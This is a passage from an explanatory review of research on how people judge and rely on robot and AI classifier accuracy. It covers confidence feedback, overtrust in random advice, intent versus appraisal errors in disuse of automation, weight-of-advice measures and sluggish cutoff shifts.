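People seemed willing to overlook a failure that the robot corrected. When the first video showed a failure followed immediately by success, perceived reliability rose by between 0.2 and 1.9 points, with no clear difference from the video that showed only success. The wrong object the robot picked up first still counts as a classification error, though not as a failed task. Violette and colleagues also found that perceived reliability recovered after people saw the robot succeed in later videos. The bets measure beliefs about the next attempt, so a recovery does not show that people had forgotten the failure or could estimate the error rate.

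### Signals of the robot's own confidence

In robotics, "feedback" sometimes means a signal of the system's confidence in its own performance. This differs from feedback about correctness because a robot can signal high confidence when it is wrong.

Suppose two robots each show high confidence on 80 of 100 cases and low confidence on the other 20. Both are right on 10 of the low-confidence cases. One is right on 76 of the high-confidence cases and the other on 60, so their overall accuracies are 86% and 70%. An operator who sees only the confidence signals cannot tell the robots apart. To learn how often high-confidence answers are right, the operator needs to know which answers were correct. The best practice trials would therefore show the signal first and the true state afterwards.

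Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, studied this kind of confidence feedback together with drops in a robot's reliability. They wanted to measure trust while people worked, because a single rating at the end misses changes and may give too much weight to the first or last events. According to *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from middle or late ones. The feedback did not affect trust, but it helped operators decide when to take control and when to leave it to the robot. It also increased their workload and made them switch between control modes more often.

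The signals may have improved decisions without changing trust because operators used them to decide when to step in but kept the same general opinion of the robot. Operators could have done this without knowing its error rate any better. The extra workload may even have left them less attention for keeping track of errors. Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. That might reduce the workload, but operators who remember the warnings and don't count the uneventful periods could think the robot is worse than it is.

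A summary of the team's project in Grantome, a database of research grants, gives a different result for trust: status feedback can improve it while increasing workload. The summary covers several years of research, so it may refer to another experiment. Either way, the outcomes are trust, workload and control of the robot, none of which shows whether confidence signals improved people's estimates of the robot's accuracy.

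### Advice without the right answer

Some robots' mistakes stay hidden from the operator. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated this in two experiments with 135 and 423 people. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to launch a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

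The robot disagreed with participants at random half the time, whether or not they were right, so its expected accuracy was 50%. When it disagreed, people changed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their initial accuracy was 72% and 65%, but after disagreement it was 54% and 41%. They were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but the difference was too small to keep the robot's advice from lowering their accuracy.

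Participants seem to have followed the robot partly because they thought it was good at the task. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and those who rated the robot higher relative to themselves were more likely to change their answers. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong but no error rate, so people could still believe it was much more accurate than it was.

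At least in this task, the classifier did not need a physical body to persuade people. In the first experiment, some people sat with a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw a projected version of it, with no detectable difference in how often they followed its advice. In the second, two talkative virtual robots, one humanoid and one not, changed people's minds in 68% and 69% of disagreements, compared with 65% for a machine that displayed its answers as text.

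Twelve cases were far too few for participants to work out that the advice was random. With enough cases, a participant who knows that he is right 72% of the time and finds that the robot agrees with him half the time could use the agreement formula to calculate that the robot's accuracy is 50%. But even a robot with 90% accuracy would agree with him on six or fewer of 12 cases in about 16% of sessions, if its errors were independent of his.

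Feedback would have made the same 12 cases much more informative. Suppose the random robot had been right on six of them and participants had learned this, either case by case or as a total. A robot with 90% accuracy would get six or fewer right in only about one session in 1,850.

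## When a corrected belief does not change use of the classifier

An operator can learn from feedback that a classifier is more accurate than they are and still use their own answers. Accurate information should correct an appraisal error, in which the operator misjudges who is more likely to succeed, but not an intent error, in which the operator knowingly chooses the worse option. Both errors lead to the same choice, so counting how many people choose themselves doesn't show which error they made.

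### Feedback and scenario training

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tried to treat the two errors separately in *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007). Operators completed 200 training trials of a target detection task, in which a machine performed better than they did. Some operators received feedback on how many errors they and the machine had made, and some of those operators also received scenario training. The operators then chose whether to rely on their own performance or the machine's.

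Of the operators who received neither feedback nor scenario training, 84% chose their own performance, compared with 55% of those who received only feedback and 29% of those who received both.

Feedback showed operators how accurate they and the machine had been, which they needed to know to compare the two. Scenario training used examples of the choice between manual and automated performance to encourage operators to choose whichever was more likely to succeed, without giving them any more information about accuracy.

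The case for intent errors rests on this difference. Comparing two error totals is easy, so operators who have just seen that the machine made fewer errors should know which option is better. If 55% of them still choose themselves over the machine, ignorance seems a poor explanation. Scenario training then lowered disuse by another 26 percentage points without adding any facts about accuracy, as one would expect if many of those operators had known the facts and disregarded them. On this reading, the remaining 29% still made intent errors after the training.

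### Whether operators believed the totals

These percentages describe choices, so they do not show whether operators believed the totals. An operator might suspect that the experimenter had made up the machine's total. Another might accept both totals as accurate but blame her own on a slow start. If the trials that count are still to come, she may expect to do better than her total and choose to rely on herself because of a false belief about her accuracy. That would be an appraisal error, even though she had read the feedback and could repeat it.

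Scenario training could also have worked by correcting beliefs. Training that encourages people to choose the more accurate option gives them a reason to recheck the totals and take them seriously. Or operators may have learned which choice the researchers wanted. Operators who had only learned that the researchers favored automation would choose even an inferior machine, whereas those who had learned to compare accuracies would choose only a superior one.

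The fall in disuse also does not reveal the number of appraisal errors, because some operators may both underrate the classifier and prefer to be judged on their own work, and feedback alone will not change their choice. The table shows two invented groups of 100 operators that would produce the same results.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose themselves only because of a false belief | 29 | 29 |
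| Choose themselves because of a false belief and a preference | 0 | 40 |
| Choose themselves only because of a preference | 55 | 15 |
| Disuse without feedback | 84 | 84 |
| Disuse after feedback corrects every false belief | 55 | 55 |

In the first group, 29 operators misjudged the classifier's accuracy, compared with 69 in the second. Feedback may therefore correct many more beliefs than the change in operators' choices suggests.

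A more direct test would ask operators, just before they choose, how many errors they and the machine would make on the trials that count. Operators who then chose themselves would be making an intent error if they had predicted fewer errors for the machine, but not if they had predicted fewer for themselves, regardless of the totals they had seen.

### The reasons people gave

In the group's earlier experiments, 81% and 67% of students had chosen to rely on themselves rather than an aid, even after learning that the aid had done far better. The choice was about trials they had already completed, so the students could not have been hoping to improve. Dzindolet and colleagues asked participants in one of their experiments to explain their decisions in writing, and the answers suggest several motives.

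Twenty-three percent wrote that they trusted the automated aid less than they trusted themselves. This sounds more like an appraisal error than an intent error, although "trust" need not mean expected accuracy. Only some participants had seen the error totals, so the figure doesn't show how many people distrusted an aid after learning that it was better.

Others felt obliged to rely on themselves. One student thought it more "fair" for the coupons to depend on their own performance, and another wrote that people should earn rewards according to how well they had done. A person could hold either view while knowing that the aid would earn more coupons, so these statements are better evidence of intent errors than the choices themselves.

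But 24 (44%) of the people with a human aid (the previous participant) mentioned a moral obligation, compared with only 9 (17%) of those with an automated aid. Taking credit for another student's work may well seem less fair than taking credit for a computer's. If so, fairness explains only a small part of the disuse of machines, at least judging by the motives people reported.

Dzindolet and colleagues also propose that choosing their own decisions over the aid's gives people a feeling of control. They infer this from participants who had made about as many errors as their aid. Most of these participants wrote that they would not have earned more with the aid, which explains why they saw no reason to switch to it but not why they preferred their own decisions. A wish for control would explain that preference, but so would habit or curiosity. Since the choice cost them no earnings, it doesn't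 show that people would accept worse results to feel in control.

People gave all these explanations after making the choice, when they may have been looking for respectable reasons. It is also debatable whether every such choice was an error. In 2002, Beck and colleagues defined this type of error as knowingly selecting the option with the lowest expected outcome. A student who values a coupon he earned himself more than one earned by a computer may get the better outcome by choosing himself. The same preference would be harder to defend in a soldier whose mistakes endanger other people.

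Higher stakes may or may not reduce such choices. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their experiments, but they did not vary either one. Their theory also implies that people work harder when the outcome matters more, and that people who are working hard are less likely to leave a task to a machine. They mention Gulf War soldiers who said in interviews that they had turned off their automated systems.

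Cornelius varied the stakes on a small scale, awarding 0, 3 or 6 credit points for correct decisions in a simulated firing task. The number of points had no significant effect on any outcome. Some participants could take advice from a machine that never erred, which suits the study of intent errors because nobody who knows the machine is always right can expect to outperform it. Participants with the machine made fewer errors overall. Compared with those without it, they made correct decisions faster and incorrect decisions more slowly. The slow incorrect decisions fit a deliberate refusal of advice better than carelessness, but doubt about the machine could also have slowed people down.

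### Beliefs and gains in face matching

Beliefs still matter despite the evidence for intent errors. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* tested 160 people on whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with a simulated face recognition system's answer on the screen. The researchers told them the system was right on 95% of pairs. Before using it, participants estimated its accuracy and their own.

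The researchers measured each person's gain as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who got 26 pairs right alone and 33 with the system gained 7 out of a possible 14, or 50%. People who thought the system was more accurate relative to themselves tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.27. An analysis of 101 people from earlier experiments found a similar correlation of 0.23, but those people gave their estimates after using the system, so their results could have influenced those estimates.

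A correlation of 0.27 is modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation between people. It also does not show that the belief caused the gain, because nobody assigned people different beliefs. People who take instructions seriously might both estimate 95% and follow the system's answers. Taken separately, people's estimates of the system's accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain (0.25) than their estimates of their own accuracy did (−0.11, not significant).

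Everyone in the analysis had correctly answered a question about the system's stated accuracy, yet their own estimates averaged 88%. At least half estimated 95% or more, so a minority with low estimates must have pulled the average down. Some of these people evidently knew what the researchers had told them but did not believe it. The same could be true of some operators in the 2007 experiment, although operators may find a total from trials they have just completed more convincing than a stated figure.

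On average, participants also scored lower with the classifier's help than the classifier did alone, even though they considered it clearly more accurate than themselves. After working alone, they thought they had been right on 64% of pairs, but the actual figure was 82%. They therefore credited the classifier with an advantage of about 24 points, almost twice the real advantage of 13. With its help they were right on 91% of pairs, 4 points below what they would have scored by accepting all its answers. So a belief that they were more accurate than the classifier cannot explain the average shortfall.

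Participants even seemed to expect to do worse than the system. They predicted that they would be right on about 82% of pairs with its help, compared with 88% for the system alone, and 79% of them predicted that they would score below 95%. The researchers suggest that people may have known they would reject some correct answers, which would resemble an intent error. But some people may not have considered that they could copy the system. Beck and colleagues would call that a recognition error, in which the operator doesn't realize that an option exists.

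Participants were sometimes right to reject the system's answers. With its help, 37 of the 160 participants scored above 95%, and 15 of them got every pair right. To beat the system, they had to recognize at least some of its errors, which they could not have done from an accurate estimate of its overall performance.

### Feedback and the weight given to advice

The face-matching researchers measured beliefs without changing them. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) assigned feedback at random but did not measure how accurate participants thought the AI model was. In two experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, people estimated the probability that each couple would want a second date after speed dating. They then went through the same couples again, revising each estimate after seeing the model's prediction. Some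 learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date. The analysis included ten couples.

Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the AI's prediction:

weight of advice = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (AI's prediction − initial prediction)

If someone starts at 40% and the AI predicts 80%, a final prediction of 60% gives a weight of 0.5, and a final prediction of 80% gives a weight of 1. Going past the AI to 90% gives a weight of 1.25, and moving away from it to 30% gives a weight of −0.25.

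Feedback increased the average weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Because the researchers assigned feedback at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the face-matching correlation. Participants could compare each outcome with both predictions, so feedback may have raised their opinion of the AI, lowered their opinion of themselves, or both. The result doesn't show which change in belief was responsible.

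Feedback improved accuracy less than it increased reliance. It reduced the error of final predictions by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the effect was not significant. This was partly because feedback made people respond to advice in more extreme ways. The share of predictions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People often moved away after following the AI on an earlier couple and learning from the feedback that their own initial prediction had been closer.

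Moving a prediction past the AI's was not necessarily harmful. Ahn and colleagues mainly scored predictions by their distance from the outcome, which counted as either 0% or 100%. On this measure, a person who thinks a second date is 70% likely does best to predict 100%, because the expected error is 30 points, compared with 42 for predicting 70%. In their analysis, overshooting became harmful only when people moved at least twice as far as the AI's advice called for. The bonus was instead based on squared error, under which the same person would do best to predict 70%.

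### Too little weight on a good classifier

Even an operator who believes the correct figure for the classifier's accuracy and wants to use it has to decide how much weight to give the classifier's answer against what he or she sees. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) examined how well people do this. In the study, 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between people. Their aided accuracy always fell short of the best they could have achieved, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

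One explanation is that people do not increase their use of an aid enough when it becomes more valuable. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests a model of this kind, a "sluggish" strategy in which operators shift their cutoff for reporting a target to favor the aid's answer, but not far enough.

The ideal shift, calculated above for Wiczorek and Meyer's quality-control experiment, grows as the aid improves and as the task gets harder, so a sluggish shift hurts performance more with a better aid. The table compares the ideal with the results if an operator always shifted by 0.5. It assumes that half the cases are targets and that the operator's errors are independent of the aid's.

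| Operator's accuracy alone | Aid's accuracy | Ideal shift | Accuracy with ideal shift | Accuracy with shift of 0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 70% | 0.47 | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
| 81% | 90% | 1.23 | 92% | 89% | 3 points |
| 69% | 70% | 0.85 | 75% | 74% | 1 point |
| 69% | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 81% | 9 points |

A shift of 0.5 is almost perfect for the operator in the top row. In the bottom row, the same shift leaves accuracy 9 points below the best achievable, and the operator would do much better by accepting every answer from the aid. But this operator still improves from 69% to 81% with the aid, and might be pleased with the result.

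People can lose accuracy this way without making an intent error. They may not realize how much more weight a 90% accurate answer deserves than a 70% accurate one. False beliefs could also produce the same pattern, because operators who judge a classifier by how often it agrees with them underestimate the differences between good and poor classifiers. *Leaving money on the table* measured the accuracy of decisions, which cannot distinguish these causes. Feedback that corrected operators' estimates of the classifier's accuracy would remove only the part of the loss caused by false beliefs.

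### Practice in using the classifier

If operators have trouble using a correct accuracy figure to make good decisions, trainers can have them practice making good decisions. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried this with a task in which people collected evidence about the movement patterns of ships. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use a machine learning aid often. They then decided for themselves how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

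Once participants were free to choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they still performed better than on unaided trials. Unlike feedback on the classifier's errors, required use lets participants experience the results of relying on the classifier, including on cases where they might otherwise have ignored it. It can also help people who would never have tried the aid enough to learn how it could help them.

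Patton and colleagues consider the approach promising for people who want to keep control over when they use automation. The improvement over unaided trials could come partly from having the aid and from general practice with the task. To isolate the benefit of required use, one would compare these participants with others who had the same aid and amount of practice but could choose from the start whether to use it. The results concern evidence collection, use of the aid and performance, so they do not show whether participants ended up with a more accurate belief about how often the aid was right.
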